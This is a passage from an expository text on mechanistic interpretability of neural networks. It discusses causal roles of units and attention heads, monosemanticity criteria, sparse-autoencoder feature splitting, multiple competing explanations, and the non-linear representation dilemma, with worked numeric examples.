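In one comparison of natural and altered states in language models, swapping learned directions, moving activations along an average difference between two groups of inputs, and rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder all produced states that differed from the natural ones. In some experiments, researchers deliberately go much further and multiply a feature's activation by as much as 15.

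An unnatural state is sometimes harmless. If the next layer only adds two activations together, raising the first by 1 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the sum unchanged. The altered state then supports the same conclusions about the network's output as the original, but it could mislead a researcher who wanted to know how much each unit contributed to the sum, because both contributions have changed.

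Grant and colleagues regard two kinds of unnatural state as harmful. In one, the intervention produces the predicted output by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, as in the example with unit 3. In the other, it changes behaviour that the researcher hasn't tested. For example, an edit might get a perfect isolation score because it changes a city's continent and leaves its language unchanged in every test question, but still make the network produce nonsense when the text is a poem.

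One remedy is to penalize unnatural states when searching for a direction. Grant and colleagues did this for distributed alignment search in a language model with 7 billion parameters. The altered states moved closer to the natural ones, and the swaps predicted the model's behaviour as accurately as before. In artificial tasks, penalizing only the directions that had an effect also made the swaps work better on unfamiliar inputs.

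But a strict ban on unnatural states would rule out some of the experiments that separability requires. If two features always occur together, every natural state has both or neither, so changing one alone produces an unnatural state. Changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its continent as Europe does too. In such cases, a researcher can show that the network's later layers respond to the two features separately, but not that the network ever uses them separately on real inputs.

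## Which of its roles did a component play on a given input?

Suppose an attention head sometimes helps a language model count upwards and sometimes helps it write acronyms. Knowing this doesn't tell us which role the head played when the model produced a particular word. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that for some networks this kind of question has no answer.

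They were writing about beliefs. In their example, Inspector Clouseau knows that the butler claims to have spent the night at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. Clouseau also believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service. If he concludes that the butler is lying, he may have relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. We normally assume there is a fact about which of these he relied on.

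This assumption requires beliefs to be functionally discrete, so that one can be active while another is idle. A person must also be able to lose a single belief. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

### Sixteen propositions in 73 numbers

Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network to judge 16 propositions, such as "dogs have fur" (true) and "fish have legs" (false). It had 16 input units, four units in the middle and one output unit, which makes 68 weights and 5 biases. Half the input units encoded the animal and the other half the attribute. After training, the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answers for "cats have legs" and "cats have scales", which were not in its training data.

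Each weight in this network helps to encode many propositions, and many weights contribute to each answer, so no part of the network stores "dogs have fur" by itself. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a particular proposition played a causal role in an answer. They also trained a second network on the same propositions plus "fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, but none of the differences corresponded to the extra proposition. This comparison is weak evidence, because networks that start from different random weights usually end up different even if they learn the same things.

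Their overall claim is that if human memory works like this network, then beliefs as we ordinarily understand them don't exist. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* rejects that step, pointing out that quantum physics doesn't vindicate our ordinary view of tables and chairs either, but that doesn't imply there are none. For causal roles, though, the important step is the earlier one, from shared storage to the conclusion that there is no fact about which stored item was at work.

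### Can shared weights make separate contributions?

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, attack this step, which they state as the claim that if the units and connections encoding one representation are active, then every other representation encoded in those units and connections is active too. They claim to have a concrete counterexample.

An invented case shows how the inference can fail. An output unit has two inputs, with weights of 4 and −2. These weights are the sum of two "memories", one with weights of 1 and 1 and the other with weights of 3 and −3:

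| Inputs | First memory contributes | Second memory contributes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, −1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Both weights store both memories, but the second memory contributes nothing to the first output. We can also delete the second memory by changing both weights to 1, just as Henry lost his belief about the keys. The output for the first pair of inputs is still 2.

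However, we chose how to divide the weights. They are also the sum of (4, 0) and (0, −2), and with that division both parts contribute to the first two outputs. The weights alone are not a reason to prefer either division, so the choice has to depend on something else, such as which inputs the network normally receives.

The network that Ramsey and colleagues trained is an intermediate case. Two of its input units are active only for dogs, so their weights contribute nothing when the network processes a proposition about cats. But the same weights help to encode all six training propositions about dogs. So there is a fact about whether those weights contributed to a given output, but that fact doesn't distinguish their role in encoding "dogs have fur" from their role in encoding "dogs have paws".

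Daniel Haybron argues in a 2000 article (abstract on PhilArchive) that any problem here comes from storing several items in the same weights, not from spreading one item over many weights. This seems right, because if a proposition had 20 weights to itself, we could tell whether the network was using it by checking those 20.

### Clark's test and Stich's answer

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a test that doesn't require separate parts. As Stich describes it in *Do True Believers Exist?*, a belief caused an action if the person would not have done it without the belief. Suppose someone sees a car crash and dials 999. They would still have dialled without the belief that cats have fur, but not without the belief that there had been a crash.

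Stich replies that the test fails when a second belief could have led to the same conclusion. Suppose Clouseau relied only on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached that conclusion anyway. The test would then give the wrong result that his belief about the train was not a cause.

Interventionists can handle such cases as they handled the walker who ducks the boulder, by holding the other route fixed. If we stop the belief about the hotel from coming to mind and then remove the belief about the train, Clouseau no longer suspects the butler. But this works only if the two beliefs' contributions are already separable. It requires a variable for whether the belief about the hotel came to mind on this occasion, and Ramsey and colleagues deny that their network has one.

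So their argument doesn't hold in general, because shared weights can make separate contributions. It still means that anyone who claims a component played one role and not another on an input has to identify some state of the network on that input that could have been different by itself.

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding a hidden, functionally discrete code would seriously undermine their case. Parameter decomposition is a step towards finding such a code, but nobody has shown that its components correspond to propositions.

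### Successor heads

Identifying which role a component played on a given input is probably easier for an attention head than for a four-unit layer, because researchers can see which words the head attends to on each input. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of a head with several roles. A successor head turns an item in a sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday".

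To find such heads, the researchers passed numbers, days, months, letters and similar tokens through the model's first layer of units and then through one head, skipping everything in between. They classed a head as a successor head if, for more than half of the tokens, it favoured the next item over every other item in the same list. They found successor heads in models ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

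They then examined one of these heads, in the language model Pythia-1.4B, on ordinary text. They took 128 random passages of 512 tokens each. At every position, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the prediction with its average and measured the effect. They sorted the cases where the head had helped into four kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| succession | "14- and" continues with "15" |
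| acronyms | "access points (" continues with "AP" |
| greater-than | the head attends to "first" and the next word is "third" |
| copying | the next word has already appeared, and the head attends to it |

Succession accounted for 38.2% of the head's total improvement to the model's predictions, and 28.7% of the improvement fitted none of the four categories. The other three behaviours therefore made up about a third.

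This is good evidence that the head helps in several kinds of context, but weaker evidence about how many roles it has, because the researchers sorted cases by the correct next word and by what the head attended to, without intervening on one behaviour at a time. Two of the behaviours may be closely related. The head's weights are biased towards later items in a sequence, so "first" raises the score of "third" as well as "second", and its greater-than behaviour might be a by-product of succession. However, Gould and colleagues found features that encode the last digit of an item's position, and these produce succession without the bias, so the head must use some other numerical information to produce it.

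Succession and acronyms look more like separate roles, but they can arise in the same context. Gould and colleagues point out that a phrase like "the First Limited Corporation" could be followed by either "Second" or "FLC".

### Heads shared between two tasks

A head can also do the same job in two different tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In the first, the text mentions Matthew and Robert and ends with "Robert gave a ring to", so the model should continue with "Matthew". In the second, the text lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and ends with a question about the pencil's colour.

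The researchers used interchange interventions and let each change reach only selected later parts of the model. Working backwards from the output, they found a similar three-step process for both tasks:

| Step | Names | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| detect a repeated word | "Robert" | "pencil" |
| direct the copying heads | inhibition heads steer them away from "Robert" | other heads steer them towards the pencil's colour |
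| copy a word | "Matthew" | "blue" |

Of the 32 heads that were among the most important for at least one task, 25 (78%) were important for both. Three inhibition heads and a head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to were important only for names, and three other heads replace them for colours. The percentage depends on the cutoff for calling a head important, and Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap.

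A copying head takes part in two mechanisms here, but in both it raises the score of the word it attends to. In a causal model with a variable for the attended word, the head has the same role in both mechanisms, and only the word differs. Reuse across tasks is therefore not enough to show that a head has several roles.

A head can be active on an input without playing the role it plays elsewhere. On the colours task, the inhibition heads are active, but they attend to the right colour as well as the wrong ones. Replacing their activity with activity from another input slightly increased the model's preference for the right answer, so they were mildly unhelpful.

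The researchers forced the inhibition heads and the score-lowering head to attend to the two wrong colours, to test whether the inhibition heads could play their usual role on this task. The model's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. It rose to 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads and to 78.1% when they changed only the score-lowering head.

These gains are less impressive than they sound, because the researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. The copying heads provide better evidence, because the researchers didn't set their attention. After the change to the inhibition heads, the copying heads attended less to the wrong colours, as the analysis of the names task predicted.

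Later studies have found only partial reuse. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that Nainani and colleagues tested the names circuit on varied prompts in 2024 and found that the model reused it with additional connections. In the paper's own experiments, heads chosen using problems written in symbols also had effects when the problems were in ordinary language. But both versions required a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might combine the evidence or just process the answer. According to the paper, researchers should not presume either reuse or its failure in a new setting.

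### Combining several causal models

If a network works differently on different inputs, no single simple model will describe it accurately. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) propose dividing the inputs into groups and giving each group its own causal model.

They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, *X*, *Y* and *Z*, each between 1 and 10. The model might add *X* and *Y* first, add *Y* and *Z* first, or add all three at once. They tested these hypotheses on each layer with distributed alignment search.

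Suppose the base is 1, 2, 3 and the source is 4, 4, 7. If the layer encodes *X* + *Y*, copying that sum from the source should give 8 + 3 = 11. If it encodes *Y* + *Z*, copying that sum should give 1 + 11 = 12.

Up to layer 4, the network encoded the three numbers separately. By layer 11, it had added them all. In between, each hypothesis about a partial sum predicted some of the outputs correctly but not others.

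A combined model contains the intermediate variables of all its component models, but only one model's variables are active on any input, and the rest have a null value. For example, the combined model might add *X* and *Y* first if *X* is at most 3, add *Y* and *Z* first if *X* is between 4 and 6, and otherwise add all three at once. Adding all three at once is the trivial model, which is always accurate but doesn't explain the steps in between, because its only claim is that the layer determines the answer.

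Pîslar and colleagues measure a combined model's faithfulness, which is its interchange intervention accuracy, and its strength, which is the proportion of inputs assigned a model other than the trivial one.

Suppose there are ten inputs. One model predicts every swap among inputs 1 to 5, and another predicts every swap among inputs 4 to 8. At full faithfulness, each model alone covers 50% of the inputs, and the two together cover 80%. The trivial model is used for the last two inputs. Using the first model for all ten would raise its strength to 100% but lower its faithfulness.

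An earlier paper, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), looked for the largest set of inputs on which one model predicts every swap. Pîslar and colleagues consider this too rigid, because one failed swap counts as complete failure. Their method lets the researcher choose a lower threshold. For each model, it starts with the inputs whose swaps succeed most often and keeps adding inputs to a group as long as the average success rate stays above the threshold. It then keeps the largest group and repeats with the remaining inputs.

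They also trained GPT-2 small on a logic task with 64 possible inputs. At full faithfulness, one pair of models covered 88% of the inputs, while each model alone covered less than 50%. At a threshold of 80%, combining models added nothing because single models already covered every input.

These results don't establish that the network switches between methods. The procedure groups inputs by their results, so adding candidate models will tend to increase coverage even if the groups follow no rule. Predicting from a new input which model applies, and then testing that prediction, would be more convincing.

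A hypothesis can also fit a group of inputs perfectly even though the network treats every input alike. Suppose a layer always passes on two numbers, *X* + *Y* + *Z*/2 and *Z*/2, and the next layer adds them. A researcher, believing the first number is *X* + *Y*, copies it from the run on a source input into the run on a base input. With a base of 1, 2, 4 and a source of 5, 3, 4, the output is 10 + 2 = 12, as the researcher predicts. If the source's third number is 6 instead, the output is 11 + 2 = 13, but the prediction is still 12. The hypothesis passes every test among the 100 inputs where *Z* is 4, and a search could easily return these as a group on which the network adds *X* and *Y* first.

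### Switching roles and playing two at once

A component that changes roles between inputs can have the same average effects as one that always plays both. Suppose we remove a head's contribution to each of two roles and measure the effect on the output:

| Input | Switching head, role 1 | Switching head, role 2 | Sharing head, role 1 | Sharing head, role 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
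| second | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the results for individual inputs distinguish the two heads. The crab neurons that switch between rhythms present the same problem, so it mattered that researchers disturbed them during each rhythm separately.

A head can play two roles at once because it outputs a list of numbers and can attend to several words. In the phrase about the First Limited Corporation, it might put a weight of 0.6 on "First" and 0.4 on "Corporation". Its output is then 0.6 times what it would write for "First" alone plus 0.4 times what it would write for "Corporation" alone. A researcher can test the role tied to "Corporation" by subtracting the second term, which leaves the first intact. Blocking the head's attention to "Corporation" is a worse test because a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the weight on "First" would rise from 0.6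 to 1 and strengthen the other role.

It is harder to tell what happened when both roles promote the same word. Suppose the model produces the word if its score is at least 1. The head's two contributions might resemble Clouseau's two beliefs in any of these ways:

| Case | Contributions | Remove the first | Remove both | Remove the first and freeze the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only the first is at work | 1 and 0 | no word | no word | no word |
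| both are at work | 1 and 1 | word | no word | word |
| the second is a backup | 1 and 0, but the second rises to 1 if the first is missing | word | no word | no word |

Freezing the second contribution at the value it had before the experiment distinguishes the second case from the third, because it prevents the backup from taking over. Removing contributions can't distinguish them. Clark's test needed the freezing experiment, which researchers can perform on a network whenever the two contributions are separate terms.

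A single unit's output has no such terms, so researchers have to separate the contributions to its input, as they did for the neuron that responds to dogs and mazes.

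## How many roles does a unit have, and is there one right answer?

To work out which of its roles a unit played on an input, we need to know how many roles it has. Researchers who call a unit monosemantic claim it has one role, but they don't all mean the same thing by that.

### Five criteria for monosemanticity

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 conference paper, lists five criteria in current use:

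- The unit fires on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description in ordinary language covers its behaviour.
- It plays a single causal role in the network's computation.
- Nobody can split it into smaller components.

According to the paper, a unit can meet one criterion for monosemanticity and fail another. Some criteria provide inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic, and others identify properties that make a unit easier for people to understand. The paper argues that only two criteria define monosemanticity. The unit must map onto a single causally relevant variable, and decomposing it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail, or grain.

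An invented unit shows how the criteria can come apart. Suppose a layer of a language model encodes whether a text is about France (*country*) and whether it is in French (*language*), each as 0 or 1. Its two units have no ReLU:

unit 1 = *country* + *language*

unit 2 = *country* − *language*

Unit 1 is active for texts about France and for texts in French. These inputs look coherent and can be described briefly and accurately as "things to do with France". But the next layer can recover *country* as half the sum of the units and *language* as half their difference. Suppose it uses *country* to predict prices in euros and *language* to predict French words. For a Canadian newspaper article in French, the units have activations 1 and −1, so *country* is 0 and *language* is 1. If a researcher sets unit 1 to 0, *country* becomes −0.5 and *language* becomes 0.5. The unit fails the causal criterion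 because it contributes to two variables that the explanation has to keep separate.

Conversely, suppose a unit is active for masculine French nouns, and later layers use it only to choose between adjective forms such as "blanc" and "blanche". The French words for book, knife and sun would all activate it. A researcher who didn't know French would see no pattern and might call the unit polysemantic, even though it carries one variable with one effect.

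The causal criterion seems better than coherence for counting roles, since it depends less on whether a unit's triggers strike people as related. It also allows for variables that don't correspond to anything recognisable in the input, such as a counter for the remaining steps of a calculation. But it needs much more evidence, because mapping a unit onto a variable requires interventions.

Even the easier criteria are hard to test reliably. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe a common procedure in which one language model explains a feature from examples and another uses the explanation to predict when the feature will be active. They imagine a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, which together account for about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of containing neither. In such a sample, an explanation that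 mentioned only Socrates would correctly predict that the feature is never active.

Averaging over features can hide a similar problem. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of sparse autoencoders and found that the features accounting for the most activation were systematically harder to interpret and more redundant. In autoencoders with thousands of features, the 10 most frequently active ones made up a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input. A set of features can therefore have a good average score even if many of the features people most need to interpret are polysemantic.

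### Is "dog" one feature or several?

The grain condition matters because almost any concept can be divided further. Jermyn and colleagues scored each unit by dividing its largest response to any feature by its total response to all features, so the score depends heavily on which features are listed. A unit that responds equally to five breeds of dog scores 1 if the list contains only "dog", but 0.2 if it contains the five breeds instead.

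The same question arises in practice with sparse autoencoders. Training an autoencoder with more candidate features often replaces one broad feature with several specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026) describe a feature by the set of inputs that activate it. A feature splits if its set is approximately the union of the new features' sets, and those sets barely overlap. They contrast this with feature absorption, in which a general feature remains but fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover.

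The autoencoder's training penalty can cause both. Suppose a layer encodes "bird" in the direction (1, 0) and "penguin" in the direction (0, 1), so a text about penguins gives the activations (1, 1). An autoencoder with these two directions needs two coefficients of 1 to rebuild the activations, for a total of 2. With a combined direction, (0.71, 0.71), it needs only one coefficient of about 1.41. The penalty favours the second solution, in which the "bird" feature is inactive whenever the text is about penguins. If every species gets a combined direction, the general "bird" feature is never active and has split into one feature per species.

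The network's activations are the same whichever solution the autoencoder finds, so the number of features in the autoencoder is weak evidence of how many roles the network's own variables have.

The grain condition reasonably allows "dog" to be the right variable for one phenomenon and too coarse for another. Suppose later layers make the word "barks" more likely for any dog, but "handbag" more likely only for a chihuahua. Splitting "dog" into the five breeds improves the explanation of "handbag" but not of "barks", because all five new features would have the same effect on "barks".

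More detail can also make an explanation worse. Suppose a network represents a mug's size (three possible values) separately from its colour (four). Seven features are enough, one for each size and one for each colour. A larger autoencoder might instead have 12 features, one for each combination, such as "small red mug". It would need only one coefficient per mug rather than two, and each feature would have a clear meaning. But if later layers use size and colour separately, the 12 features hide this. Changing mugs from small to large would take one operation with the seven features but four with the 12, one for each colour. The larger set might also lack a feature for large green mugs if there were none in the data, while the smaller set could represent them with its "large" and "green" features.

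An autoencoder with enough features could have one for every example in its training data. Each feature would have a single meaning, but the list of features would not explain how the network works. The condition that further decomposition must not improve the explanation is therefore not enough, and merging features must not improve it either.

Zhang and Wang include such a counterpart in their criteria, which rule out redundant and unused features as well as mixed ones. They describe an ideal number of concepts for a layer. An autoencoder with fewer features than that number must leave out or mix some concepts, and one with more must have some features that are duplicates or never meaningfully active. However, they define monosemanticity relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail, so that choice determines the ideal number.

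### Looking for natural units

One could try to avoid choosing the concepts by using the geometry of the activations to identify units. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, look for directions that can rebuild a network's activations accurately and remain distinguishable from one another. If an activation pattern combines at most *K* directions, they require the overlap between any two directions to be less than 1 / (2*K* − 1).

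For the three features at 120 degrees to each other, the overlap has a size of 0.5 if we use ordinary angles. The arrangement passes when only one feature is present at a time, because the limit is then 1, but fails when two can be present, because the limit falls to about 0.33. Features 1 and 2 together give the activations 0.5 and 0.87, and so would feature 3 with a strength of −1. Unless we rule out negative strengths, we can't tell from the activations which of these occurred.

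Hu and colleagues measure overlap between directions in a way that accounts for the activations the network produces. Individual units do poorly by this measure, though they would always count as distinguishable by ordinary angles because their axes are perpendicular. A new kind of sparse autoencoder did much better, scoring above 98 out of 100 for distinguishability in all eight combinations of model and dataset. More distinguishable directions also tended to have clearer meanings.

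This is some evidence that networks have natural units, but the units don't match human concepts one to one. Hu and colleagues compared the directions with a database in which experts had broken word meanings down into basic elements. A few directions each matched a whole element, but more often an element corresponded to several directions in different layers.

The condition ensures that a given set of directions can decompose each activation pattern in only one way, but another set of directions might also meet the condition. A direction that is easy to distinguish may still have no effect on the output.

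### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Choosing a phenomenon and a grain may not settle how many roles a unit has. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability lead to a single explanation. They used networks small enough that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 if its two inputs differ.

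They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85 that did so perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to interpret every unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fit the unit's activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

A single unit is enough to show how this can happen. Suppose its activation is the sum of the two inputs, *a* and *b*. To interpret it as a yes-or-no variable, we have to choose a cutoff:

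| *a* | *b* | Activation | 1 if above 0.5 | 1 if above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The unit computes OR with the lower cutoff and AND with the higher one. Both interpretations fit its activations perfectly, but they belong to different algorithms.

In this example, we have to choose between the two interpretations only because we required a yes-or-no variable. A variable with the values 0, 1 and 2 would cover both, and later layers could use either cutoff or both. Some of the 45,543 interpretations may likewise result from the restriction to logic gates rather than from real uncertainty about the network.

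Méloux and colleagues also started with an algorithm and looked for groups of units that matched its variables under interchange interventions. They tested only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches. Each algorithm matched more than one group of units.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation by the first method, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match by the second.

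Training a network to compute several logic gates at once had the opposite effect. The number of explanations fell as gates were added, up to about four. Large networks learn many tasks, so they may have fewer explanations than their size suggests. However, the researchers found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few small layers of a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s.

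### Better tests and real differences

Some of this multiplicity comes from weak tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two internal variables, *A* and *B*, both copy an input *X*, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. *A* alone can reproduce the network's behaviour, and so can *B* alone. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because these two are the same size. But interventions on one variable at a time do, as we can see when *X* is 1:

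| Intervention | Whole network | *A* alone | *B* alone | *A* and *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| set *A* to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| set *B* to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the circuit that contains both variables gives the right output every time. The one right answer here is that the network has two routes and either is enough. But better tests won't always leave only one candidate. The 159 matches in the XOR network had already passed tests based on interventions.

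Having several explanations of one network is also different from having several networks that work differently. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 recurrent networks trained to report whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. All 30 were perfectly accurate. For each network, the paper identifies the smallest set of units that could carry the relevant information from one input to another with a success rate above 90%. The set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Interventions revealed this difference, which nobody could have learned from the networks' outputs, so a question about mechanism can have a definite answer even when behaviour doesn't settle it.

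The evidence on alternative circuits in language models is mixed. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several circuits that overlap little but all closely reproduce the model's behaviour. A large model has so many possible sets of connections that some very different sets produce almost the same result, and a small difference won't change the answer if the model gives that answer a clearly higher score than the others. The paper attributes the existence of these alternative circuits to superposition.

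*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports alternative circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but concludes that they implement the same function despite their different structures. If so, they may be several samples from one mechanism rather than rival accounts of it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, reports that the alternative circuits it studied were not functionally interchangeable.

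How often alternatives occur may depend on the input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The paper also reports that two ways of disabling the same neurons, setting them to zero and giving them values from other inputs, produced completely conflicting results. Two researchers could therefore count different roles only because they disabled the neurons differently.

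### A theorem that fits any algorithm to any network

All these explanations describe a network by the units and connections it already has. Translating the activations into new variables first allows many more. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if there is no limit on the translation, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

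- The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could put them in a list, even an infinite one.
- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
- For every possible output, each layer has some state that leads to it.
- The order of the network's layers can accommodate the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these conditions are easy to accept. For example, all possible texts would fit in an infinite list. Sutter and colleagues also show that, if we ignore rounding, different inputs almost certainly produce different states in an untrained transformer. The theorem covers interchange interventions.

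An absurd algorithm shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a network detects whether a photograph contains a cat, and each photograph has a date printed in one corner. The algorithm reverses the correct answer if the date is a Monday, then reverses it back if a variable called *Monday* is 1. Because *Monday* is 1 only when the date is a Monday, and always is then, the algorithm always gives the right answer, but changing *Monday* alone would make the answer wrong.

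For simplicity, let one number stand for a layer's whole state, and let later layers answer "cat" if it is positive and "no cat" if it is negative:

| Photograph | Natural state | Answer | State we assign if *Monday* is changed | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, Tuesday | 1 | cat | −1.5 | no cat |
| cat, Monday | 2 | cat | −2.5 | no cat |
| no cat, Tuesday | −1 | no cat | 1.5 | cat |
| no cat, Monday | −2 | no cat | 2.5 | cat |

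Each photograph has its own natural state, so the translation can recover both the photograph and the date from that state. When we change *Monday*, we look up the answer that the algorithm predicts and choose an unused state that produces it. Every intervention then succeeds because the translation is a lookup table of the algorithm's predictions, even though the network never uses the date to recognise cats.

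The theorem shows that such a translation exists but not that it can be found, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn translations for the hierarchical equality task, in which a network has to detect whether the items match in both of two pairs or in neither. They compared whole units, linear translations and nonlinear translations on new examples of the same kind as the training examples.

With linear translations, the score for the variables that represent whether each pair matches fell substantially in the network's third layer. An earlier study had found the same pattern, which seemed to show where in the network these variables were. With nonlinear translations, the score was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex translation scored over 80% on a network with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%.

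They also used the names task, in which a language model must identify which of two people receives something. The proposed algorithm has a variable for whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. Nonlinear translations still matched the algorithm to models of all sizes, and matched it perfectly when the models had random weights. These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can solve the task.

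Even nonlinear translations did not always succeed. For hierarchical equality, an algorithm that first copies one of the four items and then computes the answer scored only about 50%. Sutter and colleagues suggest that their translation lacked the capacity to separate out the item. Learning a translation can therefore still be difficult, and a low score may reflect the method rather than whether the network uses the algorithm.

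The result resembles an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who argued that on simple theories of what it takes to implement a computation, far too many physical systems would implement far too many computations. One popular reply was to require that a system match the computation's causal structure as well as its sequence of states. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* presents the new theorem as a stronger version of the argument, because the theorem applies even when interventions on the system match interventions on the algorithm.

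This is a serious problem for counting roles. If any translation is allowed, we can treat a unit as part of *Monday* or almost any other variable, and the interventions will confirm it.

### Restricting translations to linear ones

The simplest response is to allow only linear translations, which rules out lookup tables like the one for *Monday*. Linear translations tracked what the language models had learned much better than nonlinear ones did. In the 410-million-parameter model, a complex nonlinear translation scored nearly perfectly throughout training, even before the model could do the task. The score for linear translations rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and was close to perfect only at the end.

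Another, independent reason to prefer them is that the next layer can use a weighted sum directly, whereas a variable that only a complicated translation can reveal may need several more layers of computation before it has any effect.

But networks don't have to encode everything linearly, and researchers have found small ones that don't. If we allow only linear translations, we may miss variables the network uses, but if we allow complex ones, we may find variables it doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they see no principled way to choose the right level of complexity.

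The same dispute arose over probes, because a powerful enough probe can memorise the answers instead of reading them from the activations. Researchers partly addressed this by measuring how much a probe could memorise, and the idea has since been applied to causal abstraction. A related check is to try the same translation on an untrained network. A score of 95% is much weaker evidence if the untrained network scores 90% than if it scores 50%.

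The linear restriction doesn't ensure a single explanation either. Méloux and colleagues found their 159 matches using groups of whole units, without rotating or mixing the activations.

### Predicting what happens on new inputs

We can also require an explanation to work on inputs that weren't used to find it. The lookup table for *Monday* fails this test because it has no entry for a fifth photograph. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't guarantee success on new inputs, and compare the translation in their proof to extreme overfitting.

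The new inputs have to differ in kind from the old ones. The translations that matched algorithms to random networks did well on new test examples, but these had the same form as the training examples. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a more demanding test. Suppose a child can say whether two shapes match in the same way as two facial expressions. If the child does this by judging each pair and then comparing the judgements, the same method should work for shapes and arrows, as long as the child can tell up from down. If the child fails, the internal state we took to mean "same" probably meant something narrower, such as "same expression".

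The same paper reports evidence from language models that this approach is useful. In 2025, Huang and colleagues used linear translations to find causal variables and showed that these helped predict how models would behave on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in another currency. The variables helped in cases that could confuse other prediction methods.

Requiring an explanation to generalise to new inputs is better than the linear restriction alone, because it gives us a reason to reject a translation other than its complexity. It doesn't guarantee a unique answer, since two explanations could make the same predictions for every new input that anyone tries. We also have to decide how far an explanation should generalise. A unit might carry one variable for prices in dollars and contribute to different variables for prices in lira, and an explanation that covers only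 dollar prices could still be correct for those prices.

The paper doesn't require generalisation for a network to implement an algorithm. It is inclined to accept that any abstraction under translation is enough, and it sees some value in the theorem, which provides a recipe for controlling the network in terms of the algorithm's variables. It treats generalisation as a further requirement that matters for predicting behaviour. This keeps the definition simple, but it means accepting that the cat network implements the *Monday* algorithm. For counting causal roles, it seems better to require generalisation from the start, because the recipe's success with the cat network comes from the lookup table.

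### Accepting more than one decomposition

Williams and colleagues object to the assumption that a network has "One True Decomposition". They find this assumption in much of the literature, including in talk of "true" features and of carving networks at their joints. Under it, feature splitting is a sign that researchers haven't found the right features yet, but if the assumption is dropped, coarse and fine features may both be correct.

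Explanatory pluralism allows several overlapping models of one system for different purposes. Biologists similarly study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without treating one level as the real one. On this view, the most useful decomposition of a neural network depends on whether researchers want to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

Pluralism works well for dogs and breeds because the broad and narrow features help answer different questions, so someone can use both without contradiction. It also fits the cat-and-car unit A. We can correctly count one role by counting its activation, or two by counting the joint variables it is part of.

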